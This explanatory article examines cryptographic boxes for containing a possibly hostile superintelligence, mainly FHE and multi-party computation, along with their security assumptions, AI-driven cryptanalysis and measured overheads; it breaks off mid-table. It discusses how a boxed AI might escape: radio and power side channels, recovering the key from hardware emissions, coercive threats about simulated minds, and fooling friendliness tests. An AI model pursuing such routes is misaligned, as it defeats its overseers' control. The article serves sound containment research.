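Several commenters worried that Hal would take over the arbiter. But Hal no longer exists when the arbiter starts, and the arbiter receives only a string of bits of an agreed length. Christiano compared this to passing a slip of paper out of the cage to a censor. He thought people could already prove how a simple enough arbiter would treat any string.

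Another commenter cited a theorem by Boaz Barak and colleagues showing that no general method can scramble a program so that others can run it without learning how it works. That theorem concerns obfuscation, in which whoever runs the scrambled program can read its output. FHE leaves the output encrypted, so the theorem does not apply to it.

### Why the encrypted run should have no effect

Christiano argued for the security of the box by reduction. He tried to show that if the box leaked, somebody could use the leak to do something cryptographers believe is infeasible. Suppose a nearby radio tends to pick up a tune whenever the computer runs Hal under encryption. The owner tosses a coin, encrypts either Hal or a harmless program of the same length, and hands the result to a listener who doesn't have the key. The listener runs it and guesses "Hal" if the tune plays.

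If the tune plays in 60% of the runs with Hal and 10% of the others, the listener guesses right 75% of the time. The encryption is supposed to keep anyone without the key at almost exactly 50%, so the listener has broken it. The scheme's security proof shows that anyone who can do that can also solve the underlying lattice problem quickly, so there can't be such a tune if the lattice problem is hard.

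The computer still warms up and emits radio noise, and both depend on the numbers it is handling. But an outsider can't tell from those numbers which program they encrypt. This gives much stronger protection than masking one channel at a time. It assumes that an attacker would have enough computing power to simulate the computer and its surroundings, and since physics is quantum mechanical, the lattice problem should also be hard for quantum computers.

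One commenter suggested that Hal could use the public key to search for data that forms a visible pattern when encrypted. Christiano replied that encryption mixes in random numbers, like the multiples and the noise in the toy scheme. If the owner keeps these numbers secret, Hal can't predict what any encrypted data will look like.

The guarantee depends on four assumptions:

- **The lattice problem is hard.** Nobody has proved this, and a proof would also settle the famous question of whether P equals NP, by showing that some problems are hard to solve although their solutions are easy to check. One commenter gave secure homomorphic encryption only about a 75% chance of existing even if P and NP differ.
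- **The key is out of reach.** The reduction concerns observers without the key. It no longer applies if the key sits on the machine that runs Hal, and it can't tell us who should be trusted with the key.
- **The hardware that handles the key does not leak.** Christiano thought that a powerful enough AI might recover the key from the radiation that such hardware emits. He suggested doing these steps on a quantum computer.
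- **There is an automatic test of friendliness** that a hostile superintelligence can't fool.

The assumption about hardware has failed in practice with a cipher that is perfect in theory. In 1943 a researcher at Bell Labs noticed spikes on an oscilloscope in a distant part of the lab as a cipher machine called the 131-B2 combined message and key. The machine was giving off radio signals from which the message could be read.

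In Christiano's most cautious version, the owner destroys the key and keeps a limited one that decrypts only approved outputs. This would also stop an owner from decrypting a rejected answer out of curiosity, which Christiano acknowledged was a real danger. He thought such a key was probably impossible on ordinary computers but might be possible with quantum mechanics.

The reduction also does not cover threats that work without a signal from the box. Some commenters suggested that Hal might create humanlike minds inside the box and torture them, and that an owner who expected this might release Hal without receiving any message. Christiano answered that this danger exists as soon as Hal's code does. That may be true in principle, but, as a commenter noted, starting to run the code makes the threat feel much more real.

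### Can anyone test for friendliness?

Yudkowsky, commenting on the proposal, objected to the test, not the encryption. He argued that the scheme is useful only if people can prove that a mind built by a hostile superintelligence is friendly, and can build a hostile superintelligence but not a friendly one directly. He thought this combination very unlikely. The proofs he had in mind would preserve the good intentions of trusted programmers while a fairly stupid program improved itself a billion times. They would not work on a finished mind built by an enemy, because checking such a mind would require much stronger methods.

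Christiano replied that it was also very unlikely that people would build a friendly AI before a hostile one. He thought Yudkowsky underestimated how much it helps to have a superintelligence write the proof. Checking a proof is usually much easier than finding one, and a computer can do it mechanically. So people need a formal language in which they can define friendliness and a superintelligence can find a proof of it, but they don't need to know how to prove it themselves.

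Christiano conceded that writing the definition might be as hard as the original problem. Yudkowsky also rejected the claim that a proof of friendliness is easier to verify than to produce, which a commenter had assumed he accepted. He gave up on writing out his reasons because they were too long.

The same discussion produced a partial answer. Any theory of how a program can change without losing friendliness yields a test, but only for programs that come with a list of approved steps leading from a program already known to be friendly. Like a controller that allows only provably safe actions, the test may reject good programs but must never accept a bad one, because Hal would be looking for exactly the rare cases in which the test fails.

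In July 2026 Anthropic reported that its model Claude had found an improved attack on a weakened version of AES, a widely used cipher. Checking the attack took longer than finding it. According to The Quantum Insider's *AI Finds New Weaknesses in Cryptographic Algorithms, Anthropic Says* (2026), Claude found it in about a week, and two researchers then needed nearly a month to be confident that it was correct.

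This doesn't refute Christiano, because those researchers were reading an argument written for people, while his arbiter would receive a formal proof. Root.cz's *Claude objavil teoretický kvantový útok na mriežkové problémy* reported that, for a later result about lattices, Anthropic also published the main claims in Lean 4, a language in which a program checks every step. People then only have to confirm that the formal statement means what they think it means. For lattices they can rely on definitions that specialists already share, but nobody has a comparable definition of friendliness.

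### Secrecy that no amount of computing can break

FHE offers computational security. The encrypted data still determines the secret, so an observer with unlimited computing power could extract it by trying every key. Perfect secrecy means that the data contains no information about the secret. The one-time pad achieves this for messages. To hide a bit, the sender tosses a coin and XORs the bit with the result. Someone who sees the encrypted bit but not the coin learns nothing, because the encrypted bit is equally likely to be 0 or 1 whatever the original bit was.

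FHE would ideally have perfect secrecy, but Yu, Pérez-Delgado and Fitzsimons (2014), in *Limitations on information theoretically secure quantum homomorphic encryption*, proved that this is too inefficient to be practical, even with quantum computers. Their proof covers schemes in which Alice sends encrypted data to Bob, who computes on it and sends back one reply, and in which the answer is always correct. If Bob's data holds no information about Alice's input, all of that information has stayed with Alice. Bob's reply can then serve only as instructions for what Alice should do to her input, so it must be long enough to distinguish his calculation from every other possible one.

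There are (2^n)! reversible operations on n bits. For 3 bits that is 40,320, so the reply needs at least 16 qubits, the quantum equivalent of bits. For 10 bits it needs almost 8,800 qubits, and for 40 bits more than 40 trillion. The theorem no longer applies if the designer gives up perfect secrecy, certainty of the right answer, or the ability to run every program. It also does not cover protocols with several rounds of messages between the parties.

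In December 2023 Terrisse, a student working on AI safety, announced a plan for a cryptographic box with an unconditional proof of secrecy. He relied on a 2013 scheme by Min Liang that was supposed to combine FHE with perfect secrecy on a quantum computer, while taking at most three times the normal running time. Terrisse wanted to implement it in a standard quantum programming language and have a computer check the proof. He expected a superintelligence to find a flaw in the finished box with about 95% probability, even if thousands of cryptographers had approved it. He intended the box for the case in which somebody ran a superintelligence anyway, and he did not want useful work from the AI and would have preferred to decrypt nothing.

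If Liang's scheme had done all this in the setting that Yu and colleagues studied, it would have contradicted their theorem. Terrisse found the flaw himself a few months later and described it in *Disproving and partially fixing a fully homomorphic encryption scheme with perfect secrecy*. The flaw involves the CNOT gate, a basic operation that flips a second bit if the first bit is 1 and otherwise changes nothing. In Liang's scheme, the encrypted data changed exactly when the hidden data did. Anyone running the computer could therefore apply the gate and check whether the encrypted data changed. If it didn't, the first bit was 0. By using each bit in turn as the first bit, they could read the whole message without the key.

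Terrisse wrote to Liang about this and got no reply, but the argument is short and easy to check. The leak occurs because each message in Liang's scheme has only one encrypted form under a fixed key. The toy scheme doesn't have this problem, since its random multiples and noise give each bit many encrypted forms.

Terrisse repaired part of the scheme by updating the key as the calculation proceeds. One party holds the key and another the encrypted data, and each updates its own part without communicating with the other. With ordinary bits, if each party XORs two of the bits it holds, the results combine to the XOR of the hidden bits. The quantum version works for the Clifford gates, which include CNOT but can't run every program unless another operation, the T gate, is added. Terrisse's search showed that the parties can't handle the T gate without extra helper qubits, but he left open whether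 helper qubits would make it possible.

### Splitting the AI between computers

In July 2026 Terrisse dropped FHE and proposed secure multi-party computation (MPC). Two groups of cryptographers had found perfectly secret protocols for MPC in the 1980s. The owner splits the AI into shares and gives them to at least three computers, which run it together while each holds only random-looking numbers.

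In a small example, all arithmetic uses remainders after division by 31. To share the secret 2, the owner picks a random slope, say 3, and draws the line 2 + 3x. Alice receives the line's height at x = 1, Bob at x = 2 and Charlie at x = 3. The owner shares the secret 4 in the same way with the line 4 + 5x.

| | Alice | Bob | Charlie | Hidden value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shares of 2 | 5 | 8 | 11 | 2 |
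| Shares of 4 | 9 | 14 | 19 | 4 |
| Sums | 14 | 22 | 30 | 6 |
| Products | 14 | 19 | 23 | 8 |

Alice learns nothing about the secret from her 5, because for every possible secret from 0 to 30, exactly one slope would have given her a 5, and all slopes were equally likely. But if she and Bob compare shares, they can extend the line back to x = 0 and find the secret, 2 × 5 − 8 = 2.

To add the secrets, each party adds its own two shares. The sums lie on the line 6 + 8x, which hides 6. To multiply the secrets, each party multiplies its two shares. These products lie on a parabola that hides 8, so recovering it takes all three points. After a few more multiplications, the three parties could no longer recover the result.

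The parties deal with this by generating shares of a random number that none of them knows, say 20. They add it to the product and reveal only the total, 28, from which no one can learn anything about the 8. Suppose their shares of 20 on a line are 26, 1 and 7. Each party subtracts its share from 28, which leaves 2, 27 and 21. These are shares of 8, again on a line. The parties can therefore keep adding and multiplying as long as they like, which lets them run any program.

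Christiano's steps also work with MPC, since the computers can run the arbiter on shares and reveal only its verdict. The security argument carries over in a stronger form. If the AI had an effect on Alice's computer alone, somebody watching that computer would learn something about the AI. The proof rules this out even for an observer with unlimited computing power, so security doesn't depend on a lattice problem being hard to solve.

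MPC replaces the hardness assumption with the assumption that the parties don't combine their shares. In a box, shares could be combined without the parties intending it. A technician with access to two of the machines could combine them, or a radio signal could carry one computer's data to another. A shared power supply is also a worry, because the total load of two computers depends on both sets of shares, and the proof covers only one set at a time. Terrisse recommends keeping the computers at least a kilometre apart, since researchers have confirmed covert channels across 87.5 metres. He would also put them underground in metal cages, connected only by a secured wire between each pair.

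More computers give more protection. With five, the owner can hide each secret so that any two together learn nothing. Two computers are too few, because with perfect secrecy they can compute XOR but not AND. The simple protocol above assumes that every party follows the rules, but the original protocols include extra steps for parties that don't.

Terrisse ran a large pattern in the Game of Life, a grid on which one can build any program, at about a third of its normal speed. His test kept all three sets of shares in one machine's memory, so it shows that the arithmetic works but not whether separate computers would keep their shares apart.

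### When AI attacks the assumptions

A cryptographic box is meant for an AI that is better at mathematics than its guards, yet the evidence that lattice problems are hard is mostly that human mathematicians have failed to solve them. Some claims to have solved them have proved wrong. On 10 April 2024 Yilei Chen published a fast quantum algorithm for some versions of LWE. Smart, a cryptographer, examined the consequences for FHE, which is built on LWE, in *Implications of the Proposed Quantum Attack on LWE*. Eight days after publishing, Chen announced an error that he could not fix, as Schneier recorded in *New Lattice Cryptanalytic Technique* (2024). In August 2026 three researchers refuted a similar claim by Daniel Simon. *Daniel Simon Claims a Polynomial-Time Quantum Algorithm for Lattice Problems* (2026) reports that they showed no repair to his proof could rescue the algorithm.

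AI systems have now found valid attacks on cryptographic schemes. In July 2026 a researcher at Anthropic, working with the model Mythos Preview, halved the effective key size of HAWK, a proposed lattice-based signature scheme. The cryptographer Matthew Green noted on his blog, Cryptography Engineering (2026), that nobody had deployed or standardised HAWK and that it uses a different lattice problem from the usual ones. CryptanalysisBench, a set of 191 code-breaking tasks, was released the same month. The Hacker News (2026) reported that five models broke 65% to 86% of the schemes in its easier tier and six to 12 full-strength schemes in the other.

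The rumours of November 2026 went much further. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson wrote on 25 November that he was virtually certain AI laboratories were withholding one or more "bombs", but far less sure what they were. *Nature* covered the rumour the next day, when no laboratory had confirmed anything, and ENTER.CO's *La "bomba" de la IA que podría romper el cifrado de internet* repeated both accounts. Elon Musk then said he had heard that a laboratory had cracked RSA, the encryption behind much of online banking. No one has substantiated this, as Metz explained in *AI has not cracked encryption yet, but it is getting closer* after Anthropic published its results.

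Those results, from 30 November, do concern lattices. Claude had found a quantum algorithm for some versions of LWE on structured lattices, whose numbers follow an algebraic pattern that makes encryption more efficient. A group of 21 cryptographers assessed it in CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026). The running time grows roughly as n^(log n), where n is the size of each structured component. If the exponent were exactly the base-2 logarithm, doubling n from 256 to 512 would increase the number of steps from 2^64 to 2^81, whereas an algorithm that takes 2^n steps would go from 2^256 to 2^512.

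The algorithm is nevertheless useless at the sizes in use. The group estimated that attacking even the smallest versions of the two current American standards would take far more than 2^1000 quantum operations, and older attacks need much less computation. Anthropic found no better attack for ordinary computers and no better quantum attack on unstructured lattices. Its other papers strengthened the case for unstructured lattices. CIRG does expect the new attack to be improved, and it mentions separate recent work that slightly speeds up attacks by ordinary computers on structured lattices.

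On 2 December three US agencies, including the National Security Agency, urged organisations to move faster to encryption that resists quantum computers. They wrote that recent advances posed no immediate and widespread threat, according to *Arsonists At The Party*, a hostile opinion piece in Eurasia Review that quotes the statement at length. The piece also quotes the head of the internet company Cloudflare, who said he had been briefed on something he could not yet describe, and a security researcher who took the announcements to mean that attacks with ordinary computers might become feasible. Neither remark is evidence of a particular attack.

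The reassurance about the two standards doesn't necessarily apply to FHE. The standards keep n at 256 and add more components to increase security. Practical FHE schemes also tend to use structured lattices for speed, but usually with one very large component whose n is in the thousands or tens of thousands. The new algorithm's advantage grows with n. The Block's *A complete nothingburger* (2026) reported that Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency Ethereum, responded to the results by saying that researchers "desperately need" other foundations for computing on encrypted data, at least as a backup.

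A working attack on the encryption would remove the proof that the box is safe, but it would not necessarily let the AI out. The reduction shows that an AI with a detectable effect would break the encryption, but not that an AI which knows how to break the encryption can have an effect. Hal sees its own data in plain form and never sees the encrypted numbers on the machine, so it would still have to work out which random numbers the owner had used. But anyone outside with a copy of the encrypted AI and a working attack could decrypt it and run it unboxed, even years after the owner had deleted the original.

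Green, quoted in Willison (2026), argues that AI could still make cryptography more trustworthy. If strong AI systems attack the new problems before the world depends on them and fail, people gain real confidence in the problems that survive. That confidence is more limited for an AI box, because the AI it is meant to hold will be stronger than the ones that failed. An owner can lower the risk by building FHE on unstructured lattices, but the machine will be slower. MPC avoids lattices altogether, provided the computers don't use lattice encryption for the messages between them. They can use one-time pads instead, but then somebody has to deliver one secret random bit for every bit the computers exchange.

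## What a cryptographic box would cost to run

Encrypting an AI multiplies the work its computer has to do. AI safety researchers call the extra burden of a safeguard the alignment tax. In August 2024, a writer in the field estimated that computation under fully homomorphic encryption (FHE) takes 1,000 to 1,000,000 times as much work as plain computation, and concluded that this would make an FHE box infeasible even after breakthroughs in hardware. The writer has since rewritten the argument but kept the range.

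### Where the estimate comes from

The range rests on little evidence. A longer working document compares encrypted and unencrypted recognition of handwritten digits. A published encrypted scheme took 1.8 seconds to classify one image, while the writer's laptop classified 10,000 unencrypted images in 9.1 seconds, or 0.91 milliseconds each. The encrypted scheme was therefore about 1,978 times slower. The working document puts the minimum slowdown at 100 times, lower than the published estimate's minimum, to allow for better algorithms and hardware.

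The writer admitted that this comparison was far from perfect. The two programs ran on different machines, and a laptop ten times faster would have raised the ratio from 1,978 to almost 20,000 with the same encryption. The encrypted time is also for a single image, while the laptop's time is an average over a long run, in which a computer can often process many images together.

For language models, the measured overhead depends even more on which machines are compared. *Cerium* (Jayashankar, Kim and colleagues, 2025) describes software that runs encrypted programs on graphics processors (GPUs), the chips that run most AI. With this software, Llama-3-8B, a language model with eight billion parameters, took 241 seconds to read an encrypted prompt of 128 tokens (words or pieces of words) on one GPU. Without encryption, it took 0.02 seconds on the same GPU and 1.5 seconds on an ordinary processor.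 The encrypted run was therefore about 12,000 times slower than the unencrypted GPU run and about 160 times slower than the run on the ordinary processor. The larger figure is the fairer measure of overhead because both runs used the same chip.

In the writer's other example, multiplying two encrypted 32-bit integers takes about 9 seconds. An ordinary processor needs roughly a nanosecond, so the encrypted multiplication would be nine billion times slower, which is 9,000 times the top of the writer's range for overhead. The schemes that people use for encrypted AI avoid most of this overhead by multiplying thousands of numbers at once.

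### Noise and bootstrapping

The writer also gave a formula in which the running time of FHE grows as λ⁴ · 2^L, where λ is the security parameter, typically 128, and L is the circuit depth, the number of operations that have to follow one another. If the formula were right, no chip could make up for the slowdown, because 2^L passes a million at a depth of 20 and a language model is far deeper.

The toy scheme in the previous section shows where such a factor could come from. Multiplying two encrypted bits multiplies their remainders, so two remainders of 7 give 49, two of 49 give 2,401, and two of 2,401 give 5,764,801. After ten rounds the remainder has 866 digits, and the key has to be larger than the remainder. The number of digits roughly doubles with each round, so it grows as 2^L over L rounds.

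Practical schemes control the noise before it gets that far. Most encrypted AI uses CKKS, named after its four inventors, which computes with approximate decimal numbers. After each multiplication the machine scales the result down, which stops the noise from doubling in length but uses up one of a limited supply of "levels". *TurboFHE* (You, Yang and colleagues, 2026) explains that the number of multiplications left is roughly proportional to the length of the encrypted numbers. So even without bootstrapping, a circuit twice as deep needs numbers about twice as long.

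When the levels run out, the machine restores them by bootstrapping, the usual name for Gentry's step of decrypting under encryption. *Static Bootstrap Placement for Encrypted Language Model Decoding* (Kanpak and Unat, 2026) uses settings that allow 13 multiplications between bootstraps. Each bootstrap takes 0.368 seconds on an H100, a common data-centre GPU. A chain of 1,300 multiplications therefore needs about 100 bootstraps, which take about 37 seconds. Doubling the length of the chain doubles this time, whereas under the formula it would multiply the time by a number with 392 digits.

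Kanpak and Unat also counted the bootstraps in real runs. Each extra token of context required 48 bootstraps per encrypted block of text in a six-layer model and 96 in a 12-layer model. Their formula, which is proportional to the number of layers, matched the measured counts to within three bootstraps in more than 11,000. Bootstrapping removes the exponential growth, much of which the working document wrongly attributes to it.

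The same settings take less time per multiplication when the blocks are full. Each block holds 16,384 numbers, and the machine multiplies them all at once. If we divide the time for one bootstrap over 13 of these block multiplications, each individual multiplication takes about 1.7 microseconds, around five million times less than 9 seconds. The results are only approximate, and a program that can't fill its blocks benefits less. But most of the work in a neural network consists of very large batches of approximate multiplications.

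One of the writer's technical claims, that encryption makes the data at least 100 to 1,000 times larger, holds up well. With the settings in *Cachemir* (2026), an encrypted block holds 32,768 numbers and consists of two lists of 65,536 coefficients, each up to 1,763 bits long. That is about 29 megabytes, or 7,052 bits per number. Language models usually store a number in 16 bits, so the data grows about 440 times.

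### Measurements on language models

Cerium's tests allow a comparison between encrypted and plain runs on the same chip, in this case a single B200 GPU.

| Task | Encrypted | Plain | Overhead |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-20 classifies a small image | 0.456 s | 0.002 s | about 230 |
| BERT-Base processes 128 tokens | 28.3 s | 0.005 s | about 5,700 |
| Llama-3-8B reads 128 tokens | 241 s | 0.02 s | about 12,000 |

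The overhead for the image classifier is probably misleadingly low. Without encryption, ResNet-20 runs only 2.5 times faster on the GPU than on an ordinary processor, while Llama-3-8B runs 75 times faster. ResNet-20 is too small to keep a GPU busy, so its unencrypted run leaves much of the chip idle. This is another reason not to extrapolate from handwritten digits. For Llama-3-8B, the unencrypted time of 0.02 seconds is rounded, so the true overhead could be anywhere from about 10,000 to 16,000 times.

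Other groups have tested the same model with prompts of the same length. Fan, Chen et al. (2026), in *An Open-Source End-to-End FHE Implementation for Privacy-Preserving Llama 3 8B Inference*, needed 366 seconds on one H100, close to Cerium's 370 seconds on the same chip. You et al. cut this to 94.5 seconds with a different encrypted algorithm. Cerium's unencrypted time on an H100 was 0.03 seconds, so the fastest of these encrypted systems is about 3,000 times slower, which is within the 2024 range and near its lower end.

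But these systems only process a prompt. Generating an answer is slower because the model has to finish each token before it can start the next. *ROSETTA* (2026) reports 1.3 to 6.8 minutes per token on a GPU for models from GPT-2 to Llama-3-8B.

Most earlier systems also need the user's help to generate text. The server sends back encrypted scores for every possible next token, and the user decrypts them, picks a token, encrypts it and returns it. This is inconvenient for a private chatbot, but in a box it would mean decrypting part of the AI's output at every step, before the arbiter (the program that checks the finished output) had approved anything.

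Kanpak and Unat's system avoids this by choosing each token under encryption, so nobody decrypts anything until the end. Of these systems, it is the closest to Christiano's box. It ran GPT-2 small, a model from 2019 with about 124 million parameters. Reading a 32-token prompt took 4,630 seconds, and each later token took 544 seconds. At that rate, a 30-token answer would take about four and a half hours after the prompt. An H100 normally produces a GPT-2 token in a few milliseconds, so the encrypted version is around 100,000 times slower.

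Letting the user pick the tokens would have reduced that overhead very little, saving the server only 2.2% of its time. Faster bootstrapping would save much more. Cerium bootstraps in 0.02 seconds on the same kind of chip, although with different settings. Kanpak and Unat calculated that bootstraps alone would take 1,569 seconds per token for Llama-3-8B, but they did not run the whole model.

### Encrypting the AI as well as its input

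All these systems protect a user's prompt from the company that runs the model. The company keeps the model's weights unencrypted, as Fan and colleagues state. An AI box instead has to hide the AI itself. If the weights are unencrypted, encrypting the input still hides what the AI computes from it, but anyone with access to the machine can copy the AI and run it outside the box.

Encrypting the weights would slow down the largest part of the computation. In *MOAI* (2026), one layer of Llama-3-8B takes about 24 seconds of GPU time per token, of which 18 are spent multiplying encrypted data by unencrypted weights. Bootstrapping takes only about 3.4 seconds. If the weights were encrypted too, each of these multiplications would be between two encrypted numbers, which is slower.

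Fan and colleagues timed one layer of the model with an older method before improving on it. Their timings give a rough idea of how much longer it takes to multiply two encrypted numbers than to multiply an encrypted number by a plain weight. Multiplications by plain weights took 38 seconds in total, and multiplications between encrypted numbers took 6.8 seconds. Given the model's dimensions, there were about 28 billion multiplications by plain weights and about 134 million between encrypted numbers, so each multiplication between encrypted numbers took about 37 times as long.

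If every multiplication in the layer were that slow, the layer would take about 24 times as long, and an overhead of 12,000 would grow to nearly 300,000. This extrapolation is crude and could be too high or too low. The multiplications between encrypted numbers in this test were small and awkward to pack into blocks, so larger ones may be more efficient. But much of the recent progress has come from handling unencrypted weights more cleverly, and those gains may not carry over to encrypted ones.

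Encrypting a model's weights would greatly increase the memory it needs. The weights of Llama-3-8B take up 112 terabytes once Cerium has converted them into the form CKKS requires. Jayashankar and colleagues compressed them to just under one terabyte by exploiting repeated patterns in the unencrypted numbers. Encrypted numbers look random, so they could not be compressed this way. Even packed as tightly as *Cachemir*'s settings allow, eight billion encrypted weights would fill about 7 terabytes, compared with 16 gigabytes for the unencrypted model.

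### Training under encryption

The 2024 writer wanted to encrypt training as well as testing, so that nobody would ever run the AI unencrypted. None of the measurements above covers training, which needs far more computation than answering questions.

Meta trained Llama 3 on about 15 trillion tokens. Training on a token takes roughly three times as much computation as reading it, because the program also has to work backwards through the network to adjust the weights. At Cerium's speed of 1.9 seconds per token, training Llama-3-8B would take about 2.7 million years on one B200, or 2.7 years on a million of them if they could share the work perfectly. Without encryption, it would take about 220 years on one chip, or weeks on a cluster of a few thousand. The encrypted figure is too low because it assumes unencrypted weights, but encrypted training produces encrypted weights.

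An owner could train the AI without encryption and encrypt it only afterwards. This would avoid almost all of the cost, but the AI would run outside the box throughout training.

### Faster chips and better software

In 2024 the writer thought that specialised chips might, with luck, reduce the overhead to somewhere between 10 times and none. The rewritten version changes that range to 10 to 100 times. In both versions the writer doubted that this would happen soon, because the problem is the amount of extra arithmetic that encryption requires, rather than ordinary chips being bad at it.

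The measurements mostly support these doubts. Cerium's encrypted time for Llama-3-8B fell from 555 seconds on the A100 to 241 seconds on the B200, which is two generations newer. But the unencrypted time also fell, from 0.04 to 0.02 seconds, so the relative overhead hardly changed.

Chips designed for FHE exist mainly as simulations. Jayashankar and colleagues compared several such designs with eight B200 GPUs running Cerium. The fastest design would be about 4.4 times as fast as the GPUs, and another would only match them. They added that these designs cannot run Llama-3-8B because it doesn't fit in their memory. Even if the fastest one could run it and kept its advantage, it would need about 10 seconds, which is still about 500 times as long as the 0.02 seconds a single GPU takes without encryption.

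Better software has helped more. In 2025 the best published time for BERT-Base on one A100 was 602 seconds. Cerium reduced it to 66 seconds, and work by You and colleagues reduced it to 24.6, a 24-fold improvement on the same chip. The 2024 argument was mainly about hardware, so it left out most of this gain. But some of the gain came from removing obvious waste, and there may be less of that left to remove.

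Adding more chips speeds up encrypted AI less than unencrypted AI, because bootstraps often have to wait for one another and the chips must exchange huge encrypted blocks. You et al. found that eight GPUs processed a Llama-3-8B prompt less than four times as fast as one. When Kanpak and Unat generated text with a small model, using up to four GPUs cut the time per token by at most 13%.

### MPC on top of FHE, or instead of it

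The 2024 writer estimated that MPC would add another factor of 100 or more, while the July 2026 proposal for an MPC box relies on MPC being orders of magnitude faster than FHE. These claims are compatible because they describe different designs.

The writer wanted several parties to share control of an FHE box by using MPC to run an already encrypted computation. Every step would incur the overhead of both methods, and the two multiply to a factor of between 100,000 and 100 million. The 2026 design uses no FHE. Its three computers do ordinary arithmetic on their own shares, and the overhead comes mainly from a few extra operations and the messages they send one another.

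Combining the two methods has one advantage, since FHE would still protect the AI if the computers leaked their shares to one another, provided that other people held the key. But the parties could share control without combining the methods, by splitting only the decryption key and letting a single computer run the encrypted AI. They would then need to cooperate only to decrypt something, which adds very little to the computation FHE requires.

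The speed of MPC alone would depend on the network. The Game of Life test that ran at a third of normal speed used one machine, so its messages took almost no time. Even there, multiplication was slow. A simple grid program that needs only XOR, and therefore no messages, ran at 133,000 steps per second, while a similar one that also uses AND ran at 4,000. Part of this difference is due to the second program being more complicated.

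The farther apart the computers are, the longer they wait for each message. Multiplications that don't depend on one another can share a message, and the computers can prepare the random numbers they need in advance, so they wait about once per layer of multiplications. Light takes 3.3 microseconds to travel a kilometre and 43 milliseconds to travel the diameter of the Earth, and real networks are slower. For a calculation with 100,000 such layers, the computers would wait at least a third of a second in total if they were a kilometre apart, and at least 71 minutes if they were on opposite sides of the world.

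The amount of data is manageable for most of a neural network's work, which consists of multiplying long lists of numbers in pairs and adding up the products. The sum of several parabolas is still a parabola, so each computer can add its own products before contacting the others, and the whole sum needs only one exchange. For Llama-3-8B, this reduces the exchanges per token from about 7 billion to about 1.4 million, which would be 11 megabytes at eight bytes each. Other operations, such as comparing two numbers or computing an exponential, can't use this shortcut and need many more messages.

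Existing systems confirm that communication is the main bottleneck. According to Fan and colleagues, MPC systems have run models as large as LLaMA-7B, but they need many rounds of messages and large data transfers. BOLT, which combines MPC with homomorphic encryption, takes 91 seconds to run BERT-Base even on a local network. Jayashankar and colleagues run the same model in 8.8 seconds with FHE alone, on eight B200s. A fast test on one machine is therefore weak evidence of speed across three separate ones. BOLT's result doesn't refute the 2026 proposal, though, because BOLT splits the work between two parties and so can't use the more efficient three-party arithmetic.

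### The overhead in years of growth

Another way to judge an overhead is by how long AI developers take to increase their computing power by the same factor. If the computation used to train the leading systems grows fivefold every year, an overhead of k equals log k / log 5 years of growth. An overhead of 1,000 equals about 4.3 years, Cerium's 12,000 about 5.8 years, and 1,000,000 about 8.6 years. If MPC alone really had an overhead of only three, it would set a developer back about eight months.

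So if a developer encrypted all its training and had the same hardware as its competitors, it could train only the kind of system they had trained several years earlier. It would stay that far behind as long as the growth rate and the overhead stayed the same.

Neither the growth rate nor the overhead is likely to stay constant. If growth slowed to threefold a year, the same overheads would mean delays of 6.3 and 12.6 years. Better encryption software would shorten the delay, as would training methods that produce the same abilities with less computation, provided they also worked under encryption. The example also assumes that the developer encrypts everything. If the developer encrypted only the final tests, the overhead would apply to much less computation.

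But the conversion is too optimistic about speed. Much of the growth in computing power comes from using more chips, and extra chips do little to speed up encrypted programs when each step has to wait for the one before. After 4.3 years, a developer might have 1,000 times as much computing power and still wait minutes for each token.

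## The case for asking what is feasible

*The pragmatic side of cryptographically boxing AI* is the 2024 essay that put the overhead of encryption at 1,000 to 1,000,000 times. Its writer thinks it is useful to know which boxes are possible, but more important now to know which are feasible. The argument goes roughly as follows:

1. The usual definition of boxing says how secure a box must be, but puts no limit on its cost.
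2. Schemes that meet the definition have a very large alignment tax.
3. Developers will not pay a tax of that size.
4. A box that no developer uses protects nobody.
5. Research should therefore concentrate on which boxes are feasible.

Anyone can check the claim about the definition by reading it. Bloom and Multicore's definition, for example, doesn't mention money or time. An unused box also obviously protects nobody. But the size of the tax and how much of it developers will accept are empirical questions, and the answers can change. The conclusion also depends on an unstated assumption that more theoretical research won't reduce the tax much. That assumption is empirical too, and is probably the weakest part of the argument.

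### Whether a secure box has to be expensive

The claim about overhead is well supported for FHE, which slows language models down by a factor of thousands. But the argument works only if the claim holds for every scheme that meets the definition, and the essay considered only FHE, alone or with MPC on top. *A solution to cryptographic boxes for unfriendly AI*, Terrisse's proposal of July 2026, uses MPC alone, with protocols that were already more than 30 years old when the essay appeared. It may have far less overhead, which shows how much an estimate depends on the scheme examined.

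Christiano had expected from the start that the computing overhead could be greatly reduced. In comments on his 2010 scheme, he guessed that an ordinary program might run a couple of billion times slower even on dedicated hardware, but that a program in a more suitable language might eventually run about 10 times slower on 20 times as many processors, or 200 times as much computing. He also thought FHE was far more powerful than the job required. He wrote that nobody had looked for a less powerful alternative because cryptographers didn't care about unfriendly AI and the people who did care thought boxing wouldn't work.

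A forum post, *I've updated towards AI boxing being surprisingly easy*, claims that an improved version of WebAssembly, a format for running untrusted programs in a sandbox, could deal with side channels without slowing programs down. But the post is about information getting into the box. Its example is an AI that can't learn virology because people left the subject out of its data. Leaving data out would not stop the AI from sending messages out of the box, and somebody has to pay for cleaning the data.

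The cost also depends on how much of the computing happens inside the box. According to the essay, even if FHE became only ten times slower than plain computation, a laboratory would need a safety budget ten times its computing budget for capabilities. This is about right if the laboratory encrypts everything. If it encrypts only a share f of its computing, with a k-fold overhead, its total bill grows by a factor of 1 + f(k − 1). With 1% of the computing in the box, a tenfold overhead adds 9% to the bill, while a thousandfold overhead multiplies it by 11. With a fairly fast scheme, a laboratory could therefore afford to box its final tests, but not its training.

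### Four senses of "feasible"

People who call a box infeasible may mean that nobody can build it, that nobody can afford it, that the people who have to use it won't, or that it will come too late. A scheme can have any of these problems without the others.

Terrisse's December 2023 plan, *Planning to build a cryptographic box with perfect secrecy*, would have run efficiently if its encryption had worked, but it needed a quantum computer big enough to run an AI, which nobody has.

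A commenter on a proposal to fund FHE research suggested putting test computers inside metal enclosures that block radio signals. Data would enter through data diodes, which let it through in one direction only, and the computers would be fully reset after each test. A laboratory could build this now from existing parts, but its researchers could hardly do all their daily work there.

Permission prompts, which ask a user to approve an AI agent's next action, are easy to build and cost almost nothing, but they depend on the user's attention. Anthropic reported in 2026 that its users approved about 93% of these requests and paid less attention to each prompt as they saw more of them. The approval rate alone doesn't prove carelessness, since most of the requests may have been harmless, but a user who approves almost every request will probably miss some of the harmful ones.

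Rough verdicts for five schemes look like this:

| Scheme | Can people build it? | Can they afford it? | Will they use it properly? | Will it be ready in time? |
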